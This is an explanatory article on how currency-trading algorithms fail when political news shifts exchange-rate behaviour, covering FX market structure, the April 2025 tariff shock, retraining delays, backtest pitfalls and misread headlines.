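# How Currency-Trading Algorithms Cope When Political News Changes the Market

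## Currency markets and the algorithms that trade in them

Currency-trading algorithms are programs that forecast exchange rates, quote prices for currencies, or place orders to buy and sell them. Banks, hedge funds and specialised trading firms build them using records of past trading. Political news, such as a referendum result or a tariff announcement, can change how exchange rates move, how they relate to the prices of shares and bonds, and how easily anyone can trade. Past data then become a poor guide, and a program that worked well for years can start to lose money or stop trading.

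### How currencies trade

The foreign exchange (FX) market has no central exchange. Most trades take place "over the counter", directly between two parties. One of them is usually a dealer, which the IMF's *Risk and Resilience in the Global Foreign Exchange Market* (2025) defines as an institution that buys and sells foreign currency from its own inventory for a profit. Most dealers are large banks. Trading runs around the clock during the working week.

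The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, coordinates a survey of currency trading every three years. Its *2025 Triennial Central Bank Survey* puts average turnover in April 2025 at $9.51 trillion a day, with the US dollar on one side of 89% of it. Some publications still use the preliminary figure from BIS's *Global FX trading hits $9.6 trillion per day in April 2025* (2025). April 2025 was an unusual month. Huang, Krohn and Sushko (2025), in *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage*, estimate that trading around the US tariff announcements added about $1.5 trillion a day. Spot trades, which exchange currencies at the current rate, made up 31% of turnover, and most of the rest was contracts to exchange currencies at a later date. Algorithms are best suited to the spot market, where the product is simple and trading is largely electronic.

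In April 2025, 59% of turnover across all instruments was electronic, and much of the rest was by telephone. Dealers match more than 80% of their customers' trades against those of other customers on their own books, where nobody else can see them. A dealer left with more of a currency than it wants can trade with other dealers. Two electronic platforms have long been central to trading between dealers. EBS is the main venue for the Swiss franc, and LSEG Matching, formerly Reuters Matching, is an important venue for sterling. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs a market in currency futures, which are standard contracts to exchange a currency on a set date at a price agreed today. Dozens of smaller platforms compete with these three.

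Currency markets have no single record of prices and volumes across all venues like the "consolidated tape" in stock markets, which limits what anyone can know about a currency move. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (BIS, 2017), a central bank investigation of a sudden fall in the pound, relied mainly on data from Reuters Matching and the CME, each of which handles perhaps 5–10% of sterling trading in normal times. In *Electronic Foreign Exchange Trading (e-FX)*, a Bank of Japan review, Onishi, Hirai and colleagues (2025) observe that electronic trading has scattered liquidity further and made the market harder to monitor. A firm that trains an algorithm has the same problem, because its data cover only the venues it can see.

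EBS and Reuters Matching each keep an order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders. If the best waiting buyer of sterling bids $1.2600 and the best waiting seller asks $1.2602, the gap, called the bid-offer spread, is two pips (a pip is 0.0001 in most exchange rates). A trader who buys and immediately sells at those prices loses two pips. A large order costs more because it uses up the orders at the best price and fills the rest at worse ones. Price impact is how far the price moves for a given amount traded. The BIS investigators measured it with the Amihud ratio, the absolute price change divided by the volume traded.

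Liquidity is the ability to trade a given amount quickly without moving the price much, so a liquid market has narrow spreads and low price impact. Liquidity varies with the time of day. Sterling is easiest to trade while London is open and hardest in the early hours of the Asian day. The order book can exaggerate liquidity because some participants post the same offer on several platforms and withdraw the rest as soon as someone accepts one. Volatility is the typical size of price changes, usually measured by their standard deviation. A market can be both volatile and liquid, although liquidity is often lower when volatility is higher.

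### What the algorithms take in and put out

A forecasting model uses past exchange rates, often together with interest rates, share prices or economic statistics, to predict how an exchange rate will move. It also outputs a matching position, such as buying euros against dollars, with larger positions for larger predicted moves. BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) calls algorithms that hedge funds and similar firms run to make a profit "opportunistic", and these forecasting models fit that label.

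A headline-trading system takes in text, such as a news wire, a central bank's website or a politician's social-media posts, classifies it as good or bad for the currency, and places an order accordingly. Such trading is hard to observe from outside. Kumano (2019), an economist at the Bank of Japan, estimated it from records of visits to a central bank's web page and found that headline trading raised volatility immediately after the Bank of Japan announced policy decisions.

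A market-making algorithm uses the order books it can see, prices from other venues such as the CME, and the amount of currency its owner already holds to set two prices, one at which it will buy and one at which it will sell. It updates both continuously. The owner earns the spread when buyers and sellers arrive in equal amounts. Otherwise, the owner may accumulate a currency that is losing value, so the algorithm shifts its prices to bring the holding back towards zero. For example, after buying too many euros, it lowers both prices to attract buyers and discourage sellers. In the spot market, the owner has no formal obligation to keep quoting.

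An execution algorithm carries out a trade that somebody else has decided to make. It splits a large order into smaller ones, based on the user's instructions and the state of the market. In the simplest design, an order to sell $60 million for yen over an hour becomes a sale of about $1 million every minute. Newer designs use statistical models to speed up, slow down or switch venues as conditions change. The BIS estimated in 2020 that execution algorithms handled 10–20% of spot trading, or $200–400 billion a day.

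Users of these algorithms face what the BIS report on them calls a trilemma. They want little price impact, little exposure to market moves while the order is unfinished, and certainty that it will finish. Selling faster shortens the exposure but increases the price impact. A user who sets a price limit may end the day with part of the order unfilled. The right balance depends on volatility and liquidity, both of which political news can change while the order is running.

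Trading algorithms also differ in whose money is at stake. Agency algorithms carry out clients' orders, while proprietary ones trade for the firm's own profit. The execution algorithms that banks provide to investors are mostly agency algorithms, while a hedge fund's forecasting model is proprietary. *Judgment Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2019) separates the two groups using data from EBS, which records whether an order came from a keyboard or a computer, and whether the computer belonged to a bank or to a non-bank trading firm. The separation is imperfect because the banks' computers probably also did some proprietary trading. The distinction matters most for the Swiss franc shock of January 2015, when agency algorithms did particular damage to market quality.

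Some orders are not based on a forecast. A stop-loss order closes a position once the price reaches a set level. An investor who bought sterling at $1.26 might leave an order to sell at $1.24, and if the price falls that far, the sale goes ahead whatever the state of the order book. Brokers also close small investors' positions automatically when losses have used up too much of the investor's deposit.

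Option hedging works more gradually. An option gives its holder the right to exchange currency at a set rate. If a dealer has sold a client the right to sell sterling at $1.24, the client becomes more likely to use that right as sterling falls towards $1.24, and the dealer loses more with each further fall. The dealer offsets these losses by selling sterling. The amount depends on the option's delta, which is the change in the option's value for a small change in the exchange rate. This option's delta grows in size as sterling falls, so the dealer must keep selling into a falling market. A dealer who had bought the same option would buy sterling as it fell, so the effect on the market depends on whether dealers have sold or bought such options. Some of this hedging is automatic and takes no account of how much the market can absorb.

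### What a distribution shift is

Write x for an algorithm's inputs and y for the outcome that matters to it. For a forecasting model, x might be the past week's price changes and y the next hour's. For an execution algorithm, x includes the state of the order book and y is the cost of the next small order. The past data follow some joint distribution, which splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

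P(x) describes how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(y|x) describes how often each outcome follows given inputs. Building a model means choosing a rule f with a small average error under P. Live trading data follow a distribution Q, and if Q differs from P, a rule that had a small average error on past data may not have one in live trading. This difference between the period used to build a model and the period in which it trades is called a distribution shift.

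One form it takes is a change in P(x), where the inputs take unfamiliar values. On the night of 7 October 2016, sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes and then recovered much of the loss. Trading volumes on Reuters Matching ran at several hundred times their overnight average. A model built on ordinary nights would have had nothing comparable in its data, so any output would have been an extrapolation. The BIS investigators found several contributing causes and no single trigger, so the episode is a better example of unfamiliar inputs than of the effect of any one piece of news.

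In the other form, P(y|x) changes, so the same inputs lead to different outcomes. For years the dollar had tended to rise when US share prices fell, but in April 2025, after the tariff announcements, both fell together. This kind of change is harder to notice. A fall in share prices is a familiar input, so a check on the inputs alone may raise no alarm, and the error shows up only once the outcomes are known. A political shock can bring both changes at once.

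Markets add a complication that many other uses of prediction lack, because acting on a forecast costs money and the cost itself can jump. For each unit of currency that a trader buys and later sells,

profit = move in the mid-price − spread − price impact

where the mid-price is the point halfway between the best buying and selling prices. Bank of England staff estimated how sterling spreads responded to volatility in the days before the October 2016 fall. When the price range within a minute widened by 10 pips, the spread rose by 0.3 pips in the daytime and by 2.0 pips at night. The estimates are rough: they come from a few days of data, with wide margins of error, and the model explained only a small part of the variation in spreads.

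Even so, they show how a trade based on a correct forecast can lose money. Suppose a model rightly predicts a rise of 2 pips, the normal spread is 1 pip and the order is too small to move the price. The trade earns 1 pip. If volatility then rises by 10 pips at night, the spread widens to 3 pips and the same trade loses 1 pip. Larger price moves may make up for the wider spread, but only if the model can predict them.

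Using data from 2015 to 2025, the IMF finds that greater economic and financial uncertainty reduces liquidity in currency markets, most of all for emerging-market currencies. But Huang and colleagues report that spreads in the main segments of the market stayed fairly narrow in April 2025 despite the volatility.

### Scheduled news, unscheduled news and robustness

Elections and referendums take place on known dates, and only their outcomes are uncertain. A firm can therefore reduce its positions beforehand, set its market-making algorithms to quote wider spreads, and keep experienced staff at their desks overnight. It also knows when to start looking for a distribution shift. However, its models have few past examples to learn from, because a country may hold a national election only every four or five years and a comparable referendum once in a generation.

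Unscheduled news includes surprise policy announcements and leaders' posts on social media. When it arrives, algorithms have their usual positions and settings, and sometimes few people are trading. The line between scheduled and unscheduled news is not always clear. Before the tariff announcements of April 2025, investors expected some change in US trade policy but were surprised by its scale.

No model can work out an unannounced political decision from past prices, so perfect prediction is the wrong test of an algorithm. Robustness here means that losses stay within a bound and that the software goes on behaving sensibly when the data shift. One way to state the first half is to require that expected loss stay below a limit B under every distribution Q in some set of plausible ones:

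E_Q[loss] ≤ B for every Q in the set

Choosing which shocks to test the software against is difficult, because too narrow a set leaves out the next shock, and if the set is too wide, only software that hardly trades will pass.

How a trading algorithm should respond to unusual conditions depends on its job. A forecasting model may do best to take a smaller position when its inputs look strange, and an execution algorithm to trade more slowly or hand over to a human trader. Market-making is harder, because the safest course for the firm is often to stop quoting, which leaves everyone else with fewer prices to trade on. Many institutions told the BIS investigators that they were content to have withdrawn during the fall in sterling, but the investigators worried that even more self-protection of this kind could be "individually rational but undesirable at an aggregate level".

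## Why models fitted to past exchange rates fail after political shocks

### April 2025

On 2 April 2025 the US government announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. Over the next three weeks US shares, US government bonds and the dollar all fell. Money and Banking's *Are US assets losing their luster* puts the largest fall in the S&P 500, the main index of US shares, at 15%, and the fall in the dollar at a little under 6%. Bond yields rise when prices fall, and yields on most US government bonds rose by up to 0.75 percentage points. The dollar kept falling, and by the end of June it had lost 10.7% since January against a basket of major currencies, its worst first half in over 50 years according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Where is the US dollar headed in 2025*.

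The dollar had behaved differently in earlier crises, when frightened investors usually bought dollars and Treasuries. They did so even in 2007–09, when the American financial system was close to collapse. *What safe haven after the April US tariff announcement?* (Baudino, Grothe and colleagues, 2025), an article from the European Central Bank (ECB), compares April 2025 with those episodes. Between 4 and 11 April the ten-year Treasury yield rose by almost half a percentage point, the third-largest weekly rise since 1986, while German yields fell. A widening gap between the two normally draws money into dollars. Standard theory also holds that a tariff raises the value of the currency of the country that imposes it. A forecaster who went by share prices, yields or trade theory would therefore have bought dollars that week. Before the announcement, speculators' bets on a rising dollar were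 at a multi-year high, but during April speculators switched to betting on a fall.

In *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage*, Huang and colleagues fitted straight lines to returns on the S&P 500 and on the dollar index:

2020–24: share return = 0.295 − 1.449 × dollar return (R² = 0.26)

2025, up to April: share return = 0.180 + 0.792 × dollar return (R² = 0.09)

R² is the proportion of the variation in share returns that the line accounts for. The correlation between share returns and the dollar changed sign, from about −0.5 in 2020–24 to about +0.3 in 2025, but both lines fit loosely. A model that predicts the dollar from shares uses the slope from regressing the dollar on shares, which is R² divided by the slope above, or about −0.18 for 2020–24 and +0.11 for 2025.

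### Why the dollar fell

A German fund that owns American shares can gain or lose on both the shares and the dollar. It can remove most of the currency risk by selling dollars forward, which means agreeing today on the rate at which it will exchange them later. The hedge ratio is the proportion of a holding that an investor covers this way.

Hedge ratios were low before April 2025, partly because hedging had become expensive. Its cost is roughly the gap between short-term interest rates on dollars and those in the investor's own currency. Huang and colleagues report that during 2022 the annual cost rose from 0.7% to 3.5% for investors hedging into euros and from 0.3% to 5.5% for those hedging into yen. Japanese life insurers cut their hedge ratio from roughly 60% to 40%, and Australian pension funds cut theirs on foreign shares from close to 30% to 20%. Hedging had also seemed unnecessary,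 because an unhedged foreign investor gets some protection for free if the dollar rises when US shares fall.

That protection failed in April. Shin, Wooldridge and Xia (2025), in *US dollar's slide in April 2025*, argue that foreign investors then rushed to hedge securities they already owned, and that this did much to weaken the dollar. A dealer that buys dollars forward from such an investor usually sells dollars in the spot market to balance its books, so the exchange rate can fall even if nobody sells a share or a bond. The main evidence is that the dollar fell most during Asian trading hours. Treasuries gained in those hours, according to Lambert (2025) in *Hedgers Contributed to Dollar Weakness*, a summary of the BIS work. If Asian investors had been dumping Treasuries, Treasury prices should have fallen.

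This evidence is circumstantial, but data on investment funds support it. *Equity Fund Hedging Contributed to Dollar Declines During Liberation Day* (Lambert, 2026) reports a later BIS analysis of euro area funds. Equity funds' hedge ratio jumped from about 0.5 to almost 1 in April 2025, then fell back somewhat. Bond funds, which had hedged heavily all along, did not drive the change.

Economists still disagree about how much hedging contributed to the dollar's fall. Lambert suggests that a loss of confidence in US markets may have started the decline, and that hedgers then reacted to it. PGIM, an American asset manager, doubts that the hedging was large enough, because hedge ratios were still at multi-year lows among Japanese life insurers, which are some of the largest private holders of US assets. Kekre and Lenel, in *What Do Asset Prices in April 2025 Say About Demand*, calculate that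 a drop in demand for dollar bonds equal to 3–12% of annual US output would explain both the weaker dollar and the higher yields, whatever the sellers' motives. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Dollar Erosion*, find that the amount investors will pay for the safety of dollar assets began to decline two years before the tariffs.

Few forecasting models include any of these quantities. Hedging contracts trade over the counter, so outsiders cannot easily track how large the unhedged positions have become. Past prices showed that the dollar tended to rise when shares fell, but not that this tendency had encouraged investors to leave their positions unhedged.

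News about tariffs was not a sufficient guide either. In *Market whiplash after the 2025 tariff shock*, Pinter, Smets and Üslü (2025) fitted a statistical model to daily values of seven variables, including US share prices, Treasury yields and the euro–dollar rate. They defined the tariff shock as the single disturbance that best reproduced how all seven moved between 2 and 3 April, then traced it through the following weeks. It reappeared on 9 April, when the US paused the tariffs for 90 days, and on 12 May, when the US and China called a truce. It explained 60–80% of the recovery in shares, copper prices, expected share volatility and short-term inflation expectations, but not why the dollar stayed low. On 10 and 11 April the dollar fell by 2.5% with hardly any tariff shock, as trading conditions in Treasuries suddenly worsened. A program could therefore have judged every tariff announcement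 correctly and still missed much of the dollar's fall. The method assumes that shocks always spread through markets in the same proportions, and the researchers acknowledge that it could miss a deeper change of regime.

In *Trading blows*, a Bank of England staff paper, Ostry, Lloyd and Corsetti (2025) dispute that the dollar's fall was surprising. They collected US tariff announcements, threats and implementations from 2018–20 and weighted each by the share of imports it affected. A 25% tariff on $100 billion of goods, out of total imports of $2.5 trillion, counts as a shock of 1%. They separated the US actions that met with retaliation within seven days from those that did not. The dollar rose after tariffs that met with no retaliation and fell when a broad group of countries retaliated. In March 2018, for instance, it weakened as soon as the US announced tariffs on steel and aluminium,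 before the European Union had set out its response. Only the rise in long-term Treasury yields in 2025 had no parallel in the earlier data.

If Ostry and colleagues are right, part of the apparent change in P(y|x) came from leaving retaliation out of x. A model with that input would have had a better chance of predicting the exchange rate. But it would have needed to predict on 2 April whether other countries would retaliate, whereas the researchers could look up what happened over the following week. It would also have had few examples to learn from, since only 14 of the 35 US actions in the researchers' final 2018–20 list applied to countries other than China.

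### Interest rates and the euro–dollar rate

Many currency models rely on the gap between two countries' interest rates, because money tends to flow to the currency with the higher rate. VoxEU's *The dollar-euro exchange rate, 2016-2018* found that two gaps, between German and US yields and between Spanish and German yields, explained 78% of the monthly variation in the euro–dollar rate. That figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because it measures the fit to the same data used to set the coefficients.

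By 15 April 2025, the Dutch bank ING judged that the link between short-term interest-rate gaps and the euro–dollar rate "has vanished". ING's *April ECB cheat sheet* (2025) reports that since the tariff announcement, the gap in two-year rates had widened in the dollar's favour while the euro jumped. Brookings' *Worrying signs for the US dollar* identifies 9 April as a particularly clear exception to the historical pattern in daily data.

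ING also publishes an estimate of the euro's short-term fair value, based on gaps in interest rates and share performance. ING's *FX Daily* (2025) put the euro about 3.5% above that estimate on 24 April. Such a difference may mean that the euro is too expensive and will fall back, or that the model no longer describes the market. A program built to treat every such difference as overpricing will sell more euros as the difference grows. ING warned that its model used correlations over the past year and tended to explain less when volatility was high. It attributed the difference to a risk premium, the extra return that investors wanted for holding dollars. On 12 June ING still found the euro, at around $1.155 to $1.16, far above the level that interest-rate gaps justified. A program that had sold euros at $1.13 in April would by then have been losing more than 2%.

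Precise estimates of how far the link weakened are hard to trust. *30-Year Currency Model That Built Wall Street Just Broke* (2025), an Investing.com article, quotes J.P. Morgan as saying that interest-rate gaps explained only about 15% of euro–dollar moves, but it does not give the period and elsewhere puts the figure at a quarter. European Commission economists Croitorov, Pataracchia and colleagues (2026) provide a firmer result. They estimate that changes in risk premia were the main reason the euro gained 7.3% against its trading partners' currencies between February and December 2025. Even this partly restates the puzzle, because the risk premium in such models absorbs exchange-rate moves that interest rates cannot explain.

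PGIM argues that the models that failed in 2025 depended on a single driver. It says that growth forecasts, surprises in economic data and fast-moving measures of investors' appetite for risk all had a good record that year, and that a model using several of them could cope when interest rates stopped predicting exchange rates. The argument is reasonable, but PGIM offers no figures and itself manages money with quantitative models. Its account of risk appetite also seems to conflict with ING's. In late April ING found that good news on trade lifted the dollar more than any other major currency. PGIM, reviewing a longer stretch of the year, found that such news had repeatedly pulled the dollar down. Both may be right about the periods they describe, in which case a model would have had to reverse the sign on its risk measure partway through the year.

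Several drivers can also fail at the same time. Wong and Arnold report in *Classic Models Are Failing FX Hedge Funds Desperate for Return* that in 2017, Donald Trump's first year in office, momentum strategies (buying what has been rising), carry strategies (buying currencies with high interest rates) and fair-value strategies had all either lost money or nearly wiped out their gains, according to Deutsche Bank. FXStreet's *EUR/USD* (2017) reports that in June of that year a Deutsche Bank strategist checked thirty variables that usually move with the euro, including interest-rate gaps and relative share prices, and found that even the best was only weakly correlated with it. Correlations had last been so low in 2007 and early 2014, both times of exceptionally low volatility. Models can therefore also fail in quiet markets, without a political shock.

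In 2026 interest rates began to matter again. Oil prices rose sharply in March, and short-term euro interest rates rose by 0.8 percentage points that month. A model that used only those rates would have predicted a stronger euro. But expected inflation had risen about as much, and ING's analysts, quoted in TMGM's *EUR/USD*, pointed out that the gap in real rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) had moved against the euro. By June, according to FXStreet's *Euro* (2026), a Société Générale strategist had written that the dollar was gradually "recoupling" with relative interest rates. Investors had come to expect several US rate rises, and the euro fell to $1.1361, below the range in which it had traded for a year, according to MUFG's *Yield differentials reinforcing the US dollar’s upward momentum*. These are analysts' interpretations rather than tests of a model, but they suggest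 that a model retrained on 2025 data to ignore interest rates would have been wrong again in 2026.

### What a reversed relationship costs

An example with invented numbers shows how a reversal turns into a trading loss. Suppose a model has learned this rule:

dollar move = −0.3 × share-price move

A model fitted to past exchange rates might use a coefficient of −0.3, which means it predicts that the dollar will rise by 0.3% for every 1% fall in share prices. After a political shock, the true coefficient becomes +0.3. (The reversal in the BIS data, from −0.18 to +0.11, was about half as large.) Share prices then fall by 5%, and the program trades before the dollar has responded. The model still predicts that the dollar will rise by 1.5%, so the program buys dollars, but the dollar falls by 1.5%.

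The loss depends on the size of the position. Many trading programs set it by volatility, holding more of a currency when its price has been steady:

exposure = target volatility ÷ estimated volatility

Suppose a program targets daily volatility of 0.5% of capital and estimates the exchange rate's daily volatility at 0.4%, based on the calm weeks before the shock. Its exposure is then 1.25 times capital. If the rate moves 1.5% against its position, the program loses 1.875% of capital, or 3.75 times the daily target. If it had already raised its volatility estimate to 1.2%, its exposure would have been about 0.42 times capital. It would still have lost money because its position was in the wrong direction, but the loss would have been 0.625% of capital, a third as large.

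A changed correlation also upsets the calculation of risk for investors who make no forecasts at all. Take a foreign investor with unhedged US shares, and assume that daily volatility is 1% for the shares and 0.5% for the dollar. To a close approximation, the volatility of the whole holding in the investor's own currency is

√(1² + 0.5² + 2 × correlation × 1 × 0.5)

When the correlation rises from −0.5 to +0.3, the portfolio's risk rises from 0.87% to 1.24%, an increase of more than 40%, although neither the shares nor the dollar has become more volatile. Baudino and colleagues warn that such shifts can make risk models inaccurate and force investors to sell.

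### How long retraining takes

The obvious remedy is to refit the model regularly on recent data. Suppose the program re-estimates its rule every day from the last 250 trading days, about one year. After the reversal, old and new days sit side by side in the sample. Let n be the number of days since the change and k the variance of share-price moves since then, relative to their variance before. (Variance is volatility squared.) If average returns are close to zero, the standard regression estimate is, apart from random noise,

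estimate = [−0.3 × (250 − n) + 0.3 × k × n] ÷ [(250 − n) + k × n]

The estimated coefficient reaches zero n days after the shock, where n = 250 ÷ (1 + k) and k is the variance of daily share-price moves after the shock divided by their variance before it. If share prices are no more volatile than before, k is 1 and the sign changes only after 125 days. If the variance has quadrupled, so that typical daily moves have doubled, k is 4 and the sign changes after 50 days, because a regression gives more weight to days with large moves.

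| Trading days since the change | Estimate, same variance | Estimate, variance × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 25 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| 50 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| 125 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| 200 | +0.18 | +0.26 |
| 250 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

Until the estimate crosses zero, the program keeps betting the wrong way, though with less conviction each day.

The reversal of 2025 may have been too short for a model like this to learn from. Baudino and colleagues found that the correlation between the ten-year Treasury yield and the dollar was positive before the tariff announcement, negative from 2 April to 15 June, and then positive again, though still weak in mid-November. ING dated the return of the usual pattern to 11 June, when soft inflation figures pushed yields and the dollar down together after ten weeks (about 50 trading days) of moving apart. A 250-day model's estimate of the relationship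 would have reached zero just as the old pattern returned, and only if variance had quadrupled.

The program would then have been slow to recover. Suppose the old relationship fully returns on day 51 and volatility returns to normal. Each new day in the sample then replaces an equally ordinary day from before the shock, so the 50 unusual days keep their full weight. The estimate stays at zero for another 200 trading days, and the program ignores a relationship that holds again. After a shock in April 2025, this would continue until about the end of March 2026. ING's fair-value model, which uses one-year correlations, faces the same kind of delay. A shorter window would reduce the delay but make the estimates depend more on chance.

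### Why backtests miss the problem

Before a firm trades with a model, it normally runs a backtest, which applies the model to past prices to calculate what the trades would have earned. The result can look solid because it draws on thousands of days of data, even if those days include few political shocks. Suppose that shocks big enough to reverse a relationship the model relies on arrive at random, once every five years on average. The chance that a five-year history contains none is e⁻¹, or 37%, and for a ten-year history it is 14%.

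Researchers also have few past shocks to study. The ECB's estimate of how markets normally react to a scare averages five episodes. Baudino and colleagues found earlier periods in which the dollar failed to act as a haven, including some before 2007, the first months of 2017 and the panic of early 2020. But a backtest that began in 2010 would contain at most a few months of such data, too little to offset good results in the other years. Past shocks can also be much smaller than new ones. Pinter and colleagues found their tariff shock at work in August 2019 as well, when the US and China were exchanging trade measures, but its largest value then was about 3 standard deviations, compared with 8.7 in April 2025.

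A rare event can distort a backtest even when investors know it may happen. Economists call this the peso problem. In the early 1970s Mexico held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest compensated investors for the risk of a devaluation, which came in 1976. Anyone who studied only the years before the devaluation would have concluded that the extra interest carried no risk.

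Past exchange rates can hide the risk of a devaluation. Suppose a currency pays 4 percentage points more interest than the dollar, and each year there is a 10% chance that it loses 40% of its value. The expected loss is 4% a year, which cancels the extra interest. But there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five years without a devaluation, and a backtest over those years would show a steady gain of about 4% a year with almost no risk. This result would be misleading even if the software and statistics had no flaws. Tuning the model on those years makes the problem worse, because it favors the settings that earned the most, which are the ones that took the most hidden risk.

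In the BIS analysis of euro-area funds, equity funds that hedged little of their dollar exposure performed better and attracted most of the new money before April 2025. Over the following twelve months, the hedged funds did better. We cannot tell from one episode whether the earlier gains were compensation for the risk of a fall in the dollar or just luck.

Repeated tuning can also make a worthless strategy look good. Suppose a firm tries 20 unrelated, worthless strategies, and each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Firms try to prevent this by reserving the last few years of data for a final test, but those years provide an independent test only once. If the strategy fails and the developers adjust it and test it again, they are fitting it to the reserved years too. With large language models, even the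 first test may be unsound, since the training data may include information about those years.

### A ten-year test of machine-learning methods

More sophisticated models do not necessarily escape these problems. In 2025 Pedersen and Crandall, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, tested 26 algorithms from four families in *Can a Machine Learning Model Consistently Learn Profitable Trading Strategies*. They simulated trading the euro against the dollar, the dollar against the yen, and sterling against the Swiss franc, using prices from November 2013 to November 2023. The algorithms made decisions every thirty minutes, every hour or every four hours. Each simulated account began the test period with $10,000 and risked 2% of its balance on every trade. The simulation deducted the bid-offer spread and the broker's estimated overnight fees, which many published tests leave out.

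In one experiment, the algorithms were trained on data up to October 2020 and traded from November 2021 to November 2023. Most broke even or lost money, but a rule using the stochastic indicator, which compares the latest price with its recent range, made more than $4,000 in the final year by trading the dollar against the yen every hour. Another rule looked promising on the euro.

The researchers then ran a harder test in which they trained every algorithm on one year of data, let it trade through the next, retrained it on that year, and repeated this through the decade.

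| Family | How it decides | Algorithms | Average yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rules | Applies one trading rule with tuned settings | 14 | −$70 to −$1,374 |
| Ensemble | Combines the votes of several rules | 1 | −$699 |
| Bandits | Learns which of the 14 rules to follow at each moment | 4 | +$11 to −$381 |
| Price forecasters | Predicts the next price, usually with a neural network | 7 | −$742 to −$1,206 |

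The 26 algorithms lost an average of $618 a year, about 6% of the starting balance. Only one, a bandit called AlegAATr, made a profit, and its $11 gain had a standard error of $106, so it roughly broke even. Of the two rules that had stood out earlier, the stochastic rule lost an average of $1,260 a year on the dollar against the yen, and the one that had looked promising on the euro finished last. Such reversals are to be expected when someone picks the best of many lucky results.

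Trading costs explain most of the losses. The more often an algorithm traded, the more it lost (the correlation between number of trades and profit was −0.97). Programs that traded at random did about as well as machine-learning algorithms that traded equally often. Bandits did best. A simple explanation that fits the results is that they traded less, though the reason may instead be that they can switch rules when the market changes. The price forecasters did poorly, which is a warning against judging such models only by how accurately they predict prices. Developers often report that accuracy but not what the model would earn after costs.

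The decade studied by Pedersen and Crandall included the Swiss franc shock of January 2015 and the British referendum of June 2016, and the sterling–franc pair was exposed to both. The published averages do not separate those days from the rest, so they provide limited evidence about political shocks. Pedersen and Crandall also modelled a small investor using a retail broker, and a bank with lower costs and better data might do better. They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

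Most of these algorithms therefore had no advantage for a shock to destroy. The researchers also note that most brokers supply only ten to fifteen years of prices, which is often too little to train a large model. Yet the market changes so much, they add, that even the older years in that data may no longer resemble the market in which the model will trade.

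## How systems that trade on headlines go wrong

A forecasting model detects a political shock only through its effect on prices, while a headline-trading system processes the news directly and can trade before most of the price move has happened. But the headline-trading system has very little time to assess whether a report is true, what it means and how much of it the market already expected.

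### One headline, step by step

On the morning of 16 July 2025, traders saw the headline "Trump Likely to Fire Powell Soon, White House Official Says". Jerome Powell was chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. In *Rate Cuts at the Expense of Fed Independence?*, Sosnick (2025) recalls abandoning a half-written market commentary when the headline appeared.

Firms rarely publish how their software would process such a headline. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik, 2026) describes a slower research version for the US dollar against the Canadian dollar. The system collects articles from news feeds, keeps those about monetary policy, removes duplicates and timestamps the rest. A language model then labels each article's implied stance on interest rates.

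Trading systems receive headlines through a feed, such as a paid news wire or a list of social-media accounts. Economic statistics come out at a set time on a known web page, but political news can break in a newspaper, a television interview or a president's post. A firm that does not follow the right source learns of the news when the price moves.

The program next checks the source. It may act at once on news from a central bank's own website but wait for a second report if the first comes from an unknown account. The headline on 16 July cited an unnamed official, and no program could check what that official knew. Even when a post really does come from a politician, what it says can be false.

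The program then extracts who is doing what, in this case that the president is likely to dismiss the Fed chair soon. The word "likely" matters as much as the verb. Software that only counts words from a list handles this step poorly, since a headline denying the plan would contain almost the same words.

To compare the news with what the market expected, the program needs probabilities. For an event that either happens or does not,

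expected move = (new probability − old probability) × move if the event happens

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Powell's dismissal would raise the euro by 5% against the dollar, and that a headline raises the probability of dismissal from 10% to 35%. The euro should then rise by 1.25%. A program that treats the headline as a completed dismissal would expect a 4.5% rise and keep buying after the price had fully adjusted. For many political decisions, even the earlier probability is a guess, because they lack the published consensus forecast that economic statistics usually have.

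The effect on the currency is no easier to predict. A more compliant Fed would probably cut interest rates sooner, which should weaken the dollar, but it might also allow more inflation, which pushes long-term yields up. Both effects appeared on 16 July. According to Deutsche Bank figures reported by Edwards (2025) in *For one hour, investors got a taste of a new world*, the two-year Treasury yield was down 0.08 percentage points at its lowest, while the thirty-year yield rose by more than 0.1 points in under an hour. A program that had learned to buy dollars when long-term yields rise would have bought them just as the dollar fell.

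Finally, the program places an order. It has to choose how much to trade, how far the price may move before it abandons the trade, and when to close the position, often while spreads are widening.

### A false report

On 3 December 2015 the ECB was due to announce its interest-rate decision at 12:45 GMT. Seven minutes before that, the Financial Times tweeted that the ECB had left rates unchanged. The ECB had actually cut its deposit rate, which banks earn on money they keep at the central bank, from −0.2% to −0.3%. In a correction quoted by Roush (2015) in *FT admits reporting mistake on European interest rates*, the newspaper explained that it had written two stories in advance and published the wrong one because of an editing error.

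The euro jumped from $1.0542 to $1.0611, or about 0.65%, according to the news agency AFP in Business Standard's *Mistaken FT tweet causes currency market flurry* (2015). CNN's *Financial Times gets market-moving story wrong* (2015) reports a rise of 0.4%, while Marc to Market's *ECB Fireworks* (2015), by a currency strategist, reports a rise from about $1.0550 to almost $1.07. None of them measures how much of the buying was automated.

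A stricter source check might not have helped. The Financial Times is a reputable newspaper, and Reuters also reported at first that the deposit rate had not changed, according to ForexLive's *Details of the ECB governing council meeting December 2015* (2015). The ECB's website had the correct figure, but a program still needed to read the line for the deposit rate and not the one for the main lending rate, which had stayed the same.

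Waiting for confirmation also costs money. As an invented example, suppose an immediate trade earns 0.8% if a report is true and loses 0.6% if it is false, while a trade after confirmation earns 0.3% and avoids all false reports. Trading immediately is then more profitable on average unless more than about 45% of reports are false, so a firm might knowingly accept losses on some false reports.

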